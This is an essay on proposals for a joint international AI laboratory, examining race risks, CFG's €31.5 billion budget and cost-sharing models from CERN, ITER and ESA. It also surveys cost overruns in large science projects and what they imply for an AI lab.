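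Some proposals combine a joint laboratory with an international inspection agency. Belfield pairs his partnership with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a similar plan from the Future of Life Institute, the agency would supervise the models that leave the laboratory, and only countries that accepted its checks could acquire large amounts of compute.

CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* makes the laboratory part of the treaty. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, but developers of higher-risk systems would need a licence. Countries could build very high-risk AI only inside the joint laboratory, and nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until there were adequate safety measures. The laboratory could make the treaty easier to accept, because governments that gave up dangerous projects at home could still pursue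 them jointly.

This is a good answer to the objection if the laboratory comes with a treaty, but CFG's does not. Petropoulos and colleagues want it running quickly and offer no way to limit what companies in California or China do. Their laboratory might produce useful safety methods, but other developers could ignore them.

A laboratory for protein or plasma models would take little attention away from a treaty, since research ministries would probably pay for it and scientists would run it. It would become a distraction only if politicians presented it as their main response to the risks of AI. Its founders could avoid this by describing it as a science project.

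### Would it add another racer?

The other worry is that a joint laboratory would intensify competition over AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers of a race between countries. A rival might overtake the country that started it, the competition might lead to war, or people might lose control of AI far more intelligent than they are. A new frontier laboratory would be one more competitor with a reason to hurry. CFG's proposal is open to this criticism because Petropoulos and colleagues want their laboratory to be able to advance the frontier one day. They hope it would set an example of safe development, but rivals would have to be willing to follow it.

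Belfield and Brundage reply that the projects they propose would eventually replace competitors. In Belfield's plan, chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Companies could then join it or continue with smaller models. A single project with a large lead could delay a model for safety testing without being overtaken. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and he acknowledges that one dominant project would concentrate power even further.

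In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the benefits also depend on replacing competitors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought expects most of the gains from an international project to come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from stopping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A joint laboratory that merely competed with existing companies would therefore lose much of its value.

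China is the hardest case for this reply. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage. His partnership would therefore end the race among allies but leave the one with China. He argues that the partnership would give China less reason to fear a surprise attack, since the United States could not easily plan one in secret with so many partners. China might still see the partnership as a coalition designed to keep it behind. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China support the same leading laboratory. That would deal with the race more directly, but the two governments would have to trust each other with a technology that both consider vital to their security. Brundage hopes that China could join his coalition after it had shown that it was secure and open about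 its work.

Whether a science laboratory would join the AI race depends on what it builds. A model trained only on particle collisions does not bring anyone closer to general-purpose AI, so it gives rival governments little reason to hurry. But a public laboratory that built the frontier system Koukoulopoulos wants would have to keep improving it to match the companies' models, and would therefore be competing with them even if only scientists could use it.

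## What would it cost, and who would pay?

A joint laboratory that trains frontier models would cost several times as much each year as CERN. One that builds only specialised scientific models could cost less than EMBL, because such models usually need far less compute. The members would have to split the cost, and the formulas that existing organisations use for this favour different countries.

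### How CFG arrived at its budget

The €30–35 billion that CFG wants for the first three years comes from a 2024 estimate by Juijn and colleagues. Their central figure is €31.5 billion, or €10.5 billion a year. They started from the hardware a laboratory would need to compete with the leading companies by 2026, which they put at 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, each containing two AI chips.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over three years |
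|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at about €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | An extra 28% within each rack of chips and 15% between racks | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Electricity | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, with the chips 80% busy | €1.5 billion |
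| Maintenance, administration and so on | A lump sum | €1 billion |

The sums are not exact. The electricity assumptions give a bill of about €0.9 billion and the percentages for connections give €5.6 billion, but the two errors cancel out.

The EU's gigafactories offer a rough check on the hardware costs. The Commission is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). At that total, seven centres with at least 100,000 chips each would cost about €43,000 per chip. CFG's estimate for its laboratory is about €61,000 per chip for equipment and buildings, so it does not look too low, although the chips may differ.

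Average pay of €500,000 per employee is very high for a public laboratory, but Juijn and colleagues note that companies offer the best researchers shares worth millions of dollars. Halving the laboratory's average pay would save only €2.25 billion, or 7% of the total.

More than three-quarters of the budget is for things the laboratory would buy once and own. But AI chips become outdated much faster than CERN's tunnel. If the laboratory replaced its chips and their connections every five years at the same price, it would spend about €3.6 billion a year on them. Staff, electricity and other running costs would add €2.3 billion. The laboratory would need roughly €6 billion a year for as long as it existed, and more to keep up with expanding companies.

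The laboratory could instead rent chips from foreign cloud companies, but Juijn and colleagues think this would make Europe too dependent on them. They also argue that if the laboratory failed, its owners could recover most of the investment in infrastructure by renting out the chips. That seems optimistic, since the laboratory might fail because competitors had newer chips, and its own would then rent for less.

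### CERN, EMBL and one AI company

CERN spends about €1.4 billion a year. EMBL spends a little over €300 million. Its member states pay less than half of that, and much of the rest comes from research grants. CFG's laboratory would cost about seven times as much as CERN. *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, an International Center for Future Generations article written by two of the report's contributors for The Parliament Magazine, compares the three-year cost to a third of Horizon Europe's seven-year budget.

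Companies spend far more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). OpenAI spent about $30 million on compute in 2017. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than half of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

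The table converts these figures at $1.14 to the euro, the rate in July 2026.

| | Approximate spending per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, compute only | €44 billion |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure (first half of 2026, doubled) | €16 billion |
| CFG's laboratory | €10.5 billion |
| CERN | €1.4 billion |
| EMBL | €0.3 billion |
| EFAI, cash only | €0.2 billion |

The comparison with companies overstates the difference in research spending. OpenAI and Anthropic use much of their compute to answer customers' requests, and a research laboratory with few users would need little compute for that. Even so, OpenAI expects to spend more on compute in one year than CFG's laboratory would spend in total over three years.

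The gap is also growing. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised its long-term compute plan by $256 billion between February and July 2026. That increase is about seven times CFG's three-year budget. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

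CFG's budget might have put the laboratory among the leaders in 2024, but it no longer would. Juijn and colleagues partly anticipated this, advising Europe not to compete with American companies on the methods those companies already use. They would divide the compute among three to ten programmes that try neglected approaches. Ten programmes would average 40,000 chips each, enough for serious experiments but too few to match the largest models.

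### How much computing is 100 million GPU hours?

EFAI's planned allowance equals about 11,400 chips running nonstop (100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year). Amazon announced in October 2025 that Project Rainier, a cluster it had built for Anthropic, contained nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own AI chips, more than 40 times as many. The leading companies have kept building since. The comparison is rough because Amazon's chips are each slower than Nvidia's best.

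The type of chip matters for EFAI too. EuroHPC's supercomputers had about 30,000 AI chips in January 2026, with another 27,000 on the way. Some are a model that Nvidia introduced in 2020, which does a fraction of the computation per hour that a new chip does. A government could technically keep its promise by offering time on its oldest machine. EFAI's statutes could prevent this by defining a standard chip and converting all contributions into hours on it.

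EFAI could use its whole year's computing hours in three months and run about 46,000 chips at once, but EuroHPC has no single machine that large. EFAI would have to either divide the work between distant computers, which slows training, or train a smaller model.

If an hour on a modern chip costs €2 to €3 to rent, the governments' hours are worth €200–300 million a year. That is more than the €160 million a year the private partners have promised, so the governments' contribution may be larger, if they deliver it.

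### Why specialised models are cheaper

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 shows how little compute an important scientific model can need. DeepMind trained the final version for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, or roughly 34,000 core hours. At €2 per core hour, that would cost less than €70,000. EFAI's annual allowance would pay for that training almost 3,000 times.

Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose model that was close to the frontier when Meta released it in July 2024. That is about 900 times as many hours as AlphaFold 2 took, and on faster chips. At the same price per hour, the training would cost about €62 million.

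EFAI could train three such models a year, but they would be far behind the current frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold each year up to 2024. If this growth continued, a frontier model in mid-2026 would need 500 to 800 million hours on the chips Meta used, or five to eight years of EFAI's allowance. The European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in February, will at least concentrate its money on a single project to train a frontier model.

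Some specialised models are much more expensive to train than AlphaFold. Training Evo 2, a model of DNA from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, took several months on more than 2,000 Nvidia chips. That suggests around five million GPU hours, still only a sixth of what Meta used.

The final training run is also a small part of the cost of a scientific model. Researchers try many versions that don't work, and they need good data. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had filled over five decades. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, replacing the structures the archive held in 2021 would cost more than $15 billion. A laboratory building a similar model for a field without such an archive might spend most of its money on experiments instead of chips.

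Where good data already exist, a laboratory could be fairly cheap. LUMI-AI, a public supercomputer for AI due to start operating in 2027, costs €387.8 million, according to Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory*. Suppose a science laboratory bought a machine at this price every five years (about €78 million a year), spent €40 million a year on electricity and maintenance, and employed 500 people at an average cost of €150,000 (€75 million a year). Its annual budget would be about €193 million, which is less than two-thirds of EMBL's and about 2% of CFG's.

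### Paying by national income

CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to the size of their economies. The Convention uses net national income, averaged over the three latest years for which there are statistics:

Member's payment = budget × member's national income ÷ all members' national income

CERN's Council can cap any one country's share of the contributions and take special circumstances into account. Germany pays about a fifth, Britain about 15%, France about 13% and Italy about 10%. Some of the smallest members pay less than 0.5% each.

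This formula is generous to small and poor countries, especially because each member has one vote. Richer countries accept it partly because they have more physicists to use the accelerators and more companies to supply CERN. CERN also has a mild version of fair return, the expectation that members win contracts in proportion to what they pay. If a country has won too few contracts, a company from that country can win an order by matching the lowest bid, as long as its original bid was within 20% of it.

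A CERN member that withholds its payment eventually loses its vote. Most members pay so little that the others could cover a missing contribution for a while, but Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. In a laboratory with the budget CFG proposes, a fifth of the annual cost would be more than CERN's entire annual budget.

Cash contributions suit an AI laboratory because the director can buy whichever chips are best that year. The political drawback is that a finance minister has to send money abroad every year and may have few new jobs at home to show for it.

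### Fixed shares, mostly in kind

ITER's members agreed that the European Union would pay about 45.5% of the construction cost and the other six members about 9.1% each. France, the host country, covers about a fifth of the European share. Once the machine is running, the EU's share will fall to 34%, while Japan and the United States will pay 13% each and the other four members 10% each.

Members provide about 90% of the construction cost in kind. To compare a magnet with a section of steel vessel, they gave each component an agreed value in a special unit of account, worth $1,000 at 1989 prices:

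Member's credit = the agreed value of the parts it delivers

The credit toward a member's official share stays the same whatever the part actually costs. If a manufacturer needs twice as much money as expected, its own government pays the difference.

Each of the six smaller contributors pays an eleventh of the official cost and gets access to all the technology, which is a good bargain on paper. Korea pays as much as the United States, whose economy is many times larger, but Korean companies have gained valuable orders and experience. The EU pays the most and hosts the machine.

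A member of the ITER fusion project can withhold its share of the parts by refusing to fund the domestic agency that supplies them. In December 2007 the US Congress cut the country's 2008 contribution from the $160 million the government had requested to about $11 million. A missing part can hold up the whole project, whereas a laboratory can spread a cash shortfall over many purchases.

Computing time is a more convenient contribution in kind than a reactor part. If Italy fails to provide its share, the laboratory can rent similar chips elsewhere, as long as it has some cash. Datasets are harder to replace, so a country that promised its hospitals' records or the measurements from its fusion experiments would have much more power over the laboratory than one that promised computing time.

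### Optional programmes and fair return

The European Space Agency (ESA) has two funding systems. All members pay for its science programme and basic running costs according to national income. Most of the budget goes to optional programmes, such as rockets and Earth observation, and each government decides which ones to join and how much to contribute.

In return, ESA tries to place contracts in each country in proportion to its contribution. It measures the result with a return coefficient:

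Return coefficient = country's share of contracts ÷ country's share of contributions

A country that pays 10% of ESA's funding and receives 8% of its contracts, weighted for their technological interest, has a return coefficient of 0.8. If the coefficient stays too low, ESA has to direct more work to that country.

Countries with a strong space industry gain the most, because they can fund the programmes their companies are good at. Governments also seem willing to pay a lot under this system. In November 2025 ESA's members pledged a record €22.1 billion for the next three years, about €7.4 billion a year. ESA is the best evidence that European governments would jointly pay for something approaching the size of CFG's laboratory.

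A government that dislikes an optional programme can decline to join it. After joining, it is committed, but it may withdraw if the expected cost rises more than 20% above the original estimate. A large contributor can also demand changes in the negotiations before each funding round.

Optional programmes could work well for scientific AI. Countries with fusion experiments could pay for a model of plasmas, and countries with large drug industries could pay for one of proteins. All members would pay for the shared computer and a core staff.

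Fair return would be harder to arrange. CFG's laboratory would spend €18 billion of its €31.5 billion on chips and connections, mostly from American suppliers. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) describes the same dependence in the EU's own plans. At most about 43% of the laboratory's budget could go back to members as contracts and salaries. If governments still demanded the full value of their contributions, the laboratory would have to build data centres or hire staff in unsuitable places.

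A laboratory could instead offer members a share of its revenue. The Centre for Future Generations suggests a shareholder system that would pay dividends from commercial models. This is simpler than counting contracts, but a laboratory that publishes most of its models may have little revenue to distribute, and needing revenue would give it a reason to publish less.

### Public computers and private money

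EFAI combines government computing time with cash from companies:

Annual resources = cash + GPU hours × value of an hour

EFAI would have about €450 million a year, made up of at least €200 million in cash and 100 million hours at €2.50 each. The companies' €160 million would be just over a third of the total, but most of the cash that pays salaries.

Governments benefit because they can use machines they have already bought. The laboratory gets income it can spend on people, and the companies may get early knowledge of the research or customers for their products. Taxpayers still pay for the computing hours that go to EFAI, and other scientists cannot use those hours. If the machines are already fully booked, a climate researcher in Finland may have to wait longer while EFAI trains a model.

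Governments can withhold their share by giving EFAI's time to other users, perhaps without announcing it. Companies can withhold theirs by delaying an instalment, unless their contracts prevent this. Each may also wait to see whether the other pays. Funding for the gigafactories is a reason for concern, since Stan put the amount committed in July 2026 at only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion.

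### Splitting CFG's budget

The top of CFG's range is €35 billion over three years, or about €11.7 billion a year. If members split this by ITER's construction shares, the European Union would pay about €5.3 billion a year and the other six members €1.06 billion each. Under CERN's current scale, Germany would pay about €2.3 billion a year, Britain €1.8 billion, France €1.5 billion and Italy €1.2 billion. The smallest members would pay less than €60 million each.

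EFAI also has seven national founders, so it can illustrate what happens if countries copy a formula without adjusting it. The table splits the same budget among them, first with Germany in the EU's place and then in proportion to their 2024 gross domestic product, used as a substitute for national income.

| Country | ITER's shares | Size of economy |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €5.3 billion | €4.3 billion |
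| France | €1.06 billion | €2.9 billion |
| Italy | €1.06 billion | €2.2 billion |
| Netherlands | €1.06 billion | €1.1 billion |
| Poland | €1.06 billion | €0.8 billion |
| Finland | €1.06 billion | €0.3 billion |
| Luxembourg | €1.06 billion | €0.1 billion |

If members paid equal shares, as they do at ITER, Luxembourg would have to pay more than €1,500 a year per resident, compared with about €15 in France, and would refuse. Equal shares work at ITER because all its members are large economies, so the arrangement would suit a group of countries with economies of similar size better than Europe as a whole.

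Basing contributions on national income gives a more reasonable result, but Germany would still pay about 15 times as much as it now pays to CERN. Its parliament would probably ask for more than one vote in return.

The science laboratory with a budget of €193 million would be much easier to finance. If members paid in proportion to the size of their economies, Germany would pay about €71 million a year, France €48 million and Luxembourg €1.4 million. Even if the budget were divided as ITER's is, Luxembourg would pay less than €18 million. A few countries could start such a laboratory without waiting for the others, and could replace a member that stopped paying.

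## Why do joint science projects run over budget?

Large joint science projects usually cost more than their members first agreed to pay, and a few have cost several times as much. Costs rise because engineers are often building a machine for the first time, scientists and politicians both prefer a low first estimate, and governments divide the work to suit their industries. An AI laboratory would avoid some of these problems because it could buy most of its equipment ready-made. But if its goal were to match the leading companies, every year of negotiation would raise its costs.

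### The record

A cost overrun is the inflation-adjusted amount by which the final cost exceeds the budget approved at the start. The figures in this table are not adjusted for inflation.

| Project | First budget | Latest cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, whole project | About $5 billion | More than $22 billion, plus €5 billion added in 2024 | About 18 years |
| ITER, US share | $1.1 billion | $3.9 billion (2013 estimate) | 20 years |
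| Large Hadron Collider (LHC), materials for the machine | 2.6 billion Swiss francs | 3.8 billion francs | About 4 years |
| FAIR accelerator, Germany | About €1 billion | €3.3 billion for a reduced first stage | About 10 years |
| Superconducting Super Collider, United States | $4.4 billion | $11.8 billion (estimate when cancelled) | Never finished |
| US contribution to the LHC | $531 million | $531 million | None |

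The first cost estimate for ITER is a weak baseline for measuring its overrun. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, traced the estimate to a 2001 design. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014) explains that the estimate was made to divide the work among the members and was not comparable to the US Department of Energy's estimates for its own construction projects.

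Cost estimates for the US share of ITER are easier to compare. When the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, the US Department of Energy expected to spend $1.122 billion and finish its deliveries in 2013. By 2013 it expected to spend $3.915 billion and finish in 2033. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that another office in the department put the cost at $6.5 billion, largely because it expected longer delays.

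In 2016, ITER's members adopted a new schedule that set the first plasma, a brief test of the machine, for 2025. That schedule failed too. In July 2024 the Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, proposed skipping the test and starting research with a more complete machine in 2034, at an extra cost of €5 billion (Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*). The nine-year gap between those dates overstates the delay, because the 2025 test would have had little scientific value. Full testing of the reactor will start in 2039 instead of 2035 (Energy Connects' *Costs Jump at World's Biggest Nuclear-Fusion Project With Delays*).

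The European Court of Auditors reports that the estimated cost of the European Union's share of ITER rose from €21.2 billion to €25.8 billion during 2024. The new estimate exceeds the $22 billion that journalists often give for the whole machine. Both figures can circulate because members contribute mostly in kind and each keeps its own accounts. The auditors also note that the ITER Council accepted the 2024 schedule as a working plan without formally approving it. The project would now end in 2059, 17 years after the current agreement expires.

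ITER was keeping to the new plan in 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Council heard at its 38th meeting that engineers were positioning sections of the vessel and had produced liquid helium in the plant that will cool the magnets. Two good years are encouraging, but the hardest assembly work is still to come.

In 1996 the CERN Council gave the LHC 2.6 billion francs, with no contingency for unexpected costs, and cut CERN's budget by 900 million. In September 2001 the managers announced that they needed another 850 million. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) lists the causes, including 180 million for assembling magnets, 150 million for unplanned prototypes, 120 million for computing and 70 million for a difficult cavern. The LHC's own budget overran by only 480 million, or 18%. The managers had expected to find the rest elsewhere in the laboratory.

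CERN's Council appointed an outside committee under Robert Aymar, who was then running ITER. He told the *CERN Bulletin* that staff had wanted the physics and technology to be as perfect as possible and had not been "really conscious of cost" (*A view from outside*). His committee found that CERN had not given the LHC enough priority after 1996. CERN's cost calculations had left out staff salaries, so work done in-house looked cheaper than it was.

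Member states reacted coolly to a request for 4% more money, so CERN covered most of the LHC's extra cost by cutting other work and drawing on later budgets. Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) describes a two-year delay to the LHC's start, payments stretched until 2010, and less running time for older accelerators, which would then shut for at least a year. In June 2002 the Council discussed a plan to redirect 500 million francs and many staff to the LHC (CERN, 2002). The laboratory cut research on future accelerators to a minimum, and the CERN theorist Alvaro De Rújula warned that such cuts might be "suicidal". In December 2002 the European Investment Bank lent CERN €300 million. The Council had foreseen a loan when it approved the collider, but CERN still had to repay it from later budgets.

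The LHC first circulated a beam in September 2008. Nine days later, a faulty electrical connection wrecked a section of the machine, which delayed the first collisions until November 2009. CERN puts the final cost of materials for the machine at 3.76 billion Swiss francs, 44% above the 1996 budget. That total includes injectors and tests that the 1996 budget did not fully cover, so the real overrun was probably between 18% and 44%.

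FAIR, a set of accelerators near Darmstadt for studying nuclear matter, has done worse. In 2015 its members agreed to add €250 million and cap construction costs at just under €1.3 billion in 2005 prices, according to Physics Today's *A FAIR deal*. With ordinary inflation, that cap would have been about €1.9 billion by 2023. That year Germany and the state of Hesse added €518 million, which brought the budget to €3.3 billion, and the money covers only a reduced first stage called First Science (GSI's *Council decides about progress of the FAIR project* (2023)). The broadcaster Hessischer Rundfunk puts the cost at €4.3 billion, according to heise online's *Particle accelerator FAIR*, which also reports that a fire postponed trial operation. In April 2026, Nilsson (2026) still gave €3.3 billion and expected first science by 2028.

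The Superconducting Super Collider in Texas was a national project, but the United States hoped to find foreign partners for it. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion at approval in 1987 to $11.8 billion in 1993, when Congress cancelled it, according to slides from JINR, a physics institute near Moscow. Adjusted for inflation, the estimate roughly doubled in those six years.

Joint projects can stay on budget. The United States supplied magnets and detector parts for the LHC at the agreed cost of $531 million and finished early, according to AIP's *U.S. Contribution to LHC* (2008), but this was only one country's share of the project, with a defined list of parts. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in Grenoble, a jointly run X-ray source for materials and biology, replaced its main ring between 2015 and 2020 for about €150 million, on time and within budget by its own account.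 It had run a similar ring for two decades and could reuse the building.

### New machines and low first estimates

Suppliers cannot reliably price something that nobody has made. When the US government signed the ITER agreement, it believed the design was 80 to 90% complete, but officials later told GAO that it had been about 40% complete. A 2007 review found that the design needed extensive changes, which delayed the specifications for American parts and raised the cost of those parts.

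In 1999, CERN's trial request for bids on the LHC's magnets brought prices about twice as high as planned, because manufacturers were charging for risks they could not yet judge. CERN spent more on prototypes so that manufacturers would understand the job better. The bids in 2001 were lower, but still about 30% over the plan.

Some first estimates are low because planners deliberately budget less than teams say they need. When CERN set the LHC's budget, it might tell a team that said it needed 100 to manage with 80, and then put 80 in the plan. This can encourage people to save, but it also hides part of the cost until somebody has to pay it. In 2001 the teams refused to sign for the lower figures, and the full cost came out all at once.

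The physicist Barry Barish, who led the design of a later collider, wrote in *Director's Corner* (2010) that cost growth is "a very common problem" for large science projects. He gave the International Space Station as the largest example and blamed its cost growth on design changes and weak spending controls. Günter (2024), in *The implications of the new ITER schedule*, relays three reasons from Barabaschi for ITER's latest delay. Only the pandemic was outside the members' control. The other two were quality problems and overly optimistic planning for a new kind of machine.

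A better estimate can look like an overrun. Between 2008 and 2013, the US estimate for its part of ITER rose to $1.7 billion above the top of its earlier range. About $770 million in new costs came from a better understanding of what the parts would cost, which the earlier budget had underestimated. Extra contingency added $681 million, and delays added $544 million.

### Seven suppliers and a weak centre

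ITER's members divided up components that one manufacturer could have made more cheaply, so that their industries would all gain experience. Companies in six countries make superconducting cable for the magnets. Europe and Korea share the work of building the vessel. *Pull together for fusion* says this was expensive because each manufacturer had to build its own trial pieces and prove its own methods, and the two worked to different tolerances. A change in one component then forced changes in others. The arguments over the vessel alone had cost tens of millions of euros.

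A stronger central organisation might have settled such arguments sooner. ITER's agreement requires an outside review of its management every two years. The 2013 review team, led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". The Council restricted the report to a small group of readers, but the New Yorker obtained the summary and published it.

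According to Science (2014), reviewers of the ITER fusion reactor project found that its Council acted only on unanimous decisions, which had a devastating effect on cost and schedule. National agencies that disagreed with the central managers sometimes went around them and complained through their governments' delegates. Staff nationalities had to match the division of funding, which made it harder to hire the best person for a job. The reviewers wanted a new Director-General and fewer senior managers. A design dispute had also stopped work on the reactor's foundations for eight months.

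ITER (2014) announced that its Council had approved reforms in response to every recommendation. A new Director-General, Bernard Bigot, took over in 2015, but better management could not undo the division of the parts among ITER's members. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011 with little result, and the reforms after 2013 did not stop the cost from rising. In 2018 the EU's auditors reported that construction was 82% more expensive than estimated in 2010, according to Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors’ concerns* (2018).

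CERN had much stronger central management, but in 2001 its managers still failed to notice the LHC's overrun in time. Their authority mattered more afterwards, when they could move staff, close machines and postpone the start, mostly without asking 20 governments to change a treaty. *Changing the culture of big science* (Maiani, 2002), the Director-General's own account, reports that the LHC's overrun was about the same percentage as that of CERN's previous collider. But the LHC cost three times as much, so the missing sum was too large for the laboratory to absorb quietly.

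### Why members stay

Once governments have spent a lot on a project, it can make sense for them to finish it at a price they would have rejected at the start. Suppose a group of countries approves a machine for €1 billion because they think it is worth €1.5 billion. After spending €900 million, they learn that it needs another €1.1 billion. They would have rejected a machine that cost €2 billion, but stopping now would save only €1.1 billion and lose something worth €1.5 billion. If the new estimate is right, they should continue. People who give a low first estimate therefore benefit if they can hide the true cost until construction is well under way. Governments are also tempted to believe the new estimate when they shouldn't.

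The United States left ITER in the late 1990s, during the design stage, and came back in 2003. Leaving during construction has proved harder. In 2014 Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the project, threatened to cut all $150 million the government had requested for the next year. The Department of Energy had already spent $692 million, mostly on parts that would be useless anywhere else, and the United States stayed in the project.

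A host government is in the weakest position when costs rise, because it has the half-finished building. Germany paid its extra €518 million for FAIR in advance and expects the other shareholders to contribute "in principle", according to a German parliament paper. Poland promised €43.2 million on condition that FAIR builds an experiment outside the first stage. Russia's state nuclear company is still a shareholder, although Germany suspended scientific cooperation with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

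Congress could cancel the Super Collider because the project had no treaty partners to compensate, but doing so wasted the $2 billion already spent. Membership by treaty makes such waste less likely, though it also makes it harder to stop a project that should be stopped.

### Flyvbjerg's data

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, has spent decades collecting the budgets and final costs of large projects. His first big study, with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl in 2002, covered 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 28% after inflation, and overruns had not shrunk in 70 years.

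His later database has more than 16,000 projects of over 20 types, from tunnels to the Olympic Games. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report that about 48% of them kept to their budget, 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Overruns vary a great deal by type:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
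| Nuclear power stations | 120% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Buildings | 62% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Wind farms | 13% |
| Solar farms | 1% |

Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute the small overruns at the bottom of the table to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders learn quickly and a mistake in one panel costs little. A nuclear power station is closer to a single enormous object. ITER and most accelerators resemble the power station, although the LHC has 1,232 nearly identical main magnets, which may partly explain why it did better.

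IT projects run 73% over budget on average, but most stay below that figure. About 18% overrun by at least half, and those cost on average more than five times what their owners planned. A finance minister should worry more about that group than about the average.

The data have weaknesses. The projects are not a random sample, because Flyvbjerg could include only those whose owners kept and shared good records. The published table has no row for science laboratories, and outsiders can't fully check the database because much of it is private. The results also depend on which budget counts as the first one. Flyvbjerg generally uses the budget at the final decision to build, but Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, have argued that he sometimes starts too early and treats later changes in scope as errors in the estimate. By a strict standard, ITER's $5 billion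 might not count as a budget.

Data on past overruns are still useful for forecasting. Planners normally add up the cost of each part, which leaves out unforeseen problems. Flyvbjerg recommends reference class forecasting, an idea he took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A planner finds similar finished projects, checks how far each exceeded its budget, and adjusts the new estimate to match. Britain's transport ministry adopted the method in 2004. Half of the comparable rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. A railway estimated at £1 billion would therefore need £1.4 billion for an even chance of staying within budget, and £1.57 billion for a four-in-five chance.

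The available evidence, including the overruns at the LHC, FAIR and ITER, suggests that the founders of a joint laboratory should set aside a contingency. They would struggle to find enough similar projects to estimate how large it should be, because there are only a few dozen large international ones and the best-known are often those that went badly.

### Which causes would carry over to AI?

More than half of the budget of CFG's proposed laboratory would go on chips and the connections between them. These are standard products with known prices, and the laboratory could order them in batches. If money ran short, it could buy fewer. A cluster with 90% of its planned chips can do roughly 90% of the work, whereas a fusion reactor can't run at all with an incomplete vessel.

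The laboratory loses this protection if it orders chips that don't exist yet. In 2015 the US government ordered a supercomputer called Aurora from Intel, to be built with Intel's next generation of processors and delivered in 2018. Intel abandoned those processors, the government changed the order to a far more powerful machine, and the last parts arrived in 2023. Intel bore some of the extra cost, but scientists had to wait five years longer for a machine. European governments that want their laboratory to run on new European chips can expect similar problems.

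The costs of buildings and power supplies are less predictable than those of chips. A rough forecast for CFG's laboratory might assume that chips and connections run 1% over budget, as solar farms do, and that the €6.5 billion of buildings and power equipment runs 62% over, as ordinary buildings do. The total overrun would then be about €4.2 billion, or 13%. Classing the entire laboratory as an IT project would instead give an overrun of 73%, or €23 billion. The gap between the two forecasts mostly reflects the choice of comparison. The lower figure seems more reasonable for planning, because spending on staff and electricity is easy to limit.

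Research itself rarely exceeds its budget. Managers can stop training runs when the money runs out, so the laboratory would be more likely to produce a disappointing model than to overspend heavily. That would strain members' budgets less, but they would still not get what they paid for.

Dividing the work by country could cause the same duplication as at ITER. Finland's public supercomputer LUMI runs on AMD chips, while Germany's JUPITER and Italy's Leonardo use Nvidia's. Software written for one company's chips does not run equally well on the other's. If members contributed time on all three machines, engineers would have to adapt and test the same program repeatedly, much as ITER's two vessel manufacturers each had to prove their own methods. If members contributed money instead, a central team could choose one type of chip.

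Governments could leave an AI laboratory more easily than they could leave ITER. They would lose some money, but they could rent out the laboratory's chips and data centre, whereas a half-built reactor would have little other use.

### Chips that age while governments negotiate

CERN finished its Proton Synchrotron accelerator in 1959 and still uses it to feed particles to the LHC. AI chips don't last nearly as long. Nvidia has released a new generation about every two years since 2020. In 2025 Amazon began writing off some of its servers over five years instead of six, partly because AI technology was advancing so quickly.

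A delay after the laboratory has bought its chips is therefore expensive. If the chips are useful for five years and their building is a year late, the laboratory loses about a fifth of their value. For CFG's €18 billion of chips and connections, that is about €3.6 billion. CERN's magnets also arrived before the LHC was ready, but they lost hardly any usefulness in storage. An AI laboratory should order its chips last, after the power supply works.

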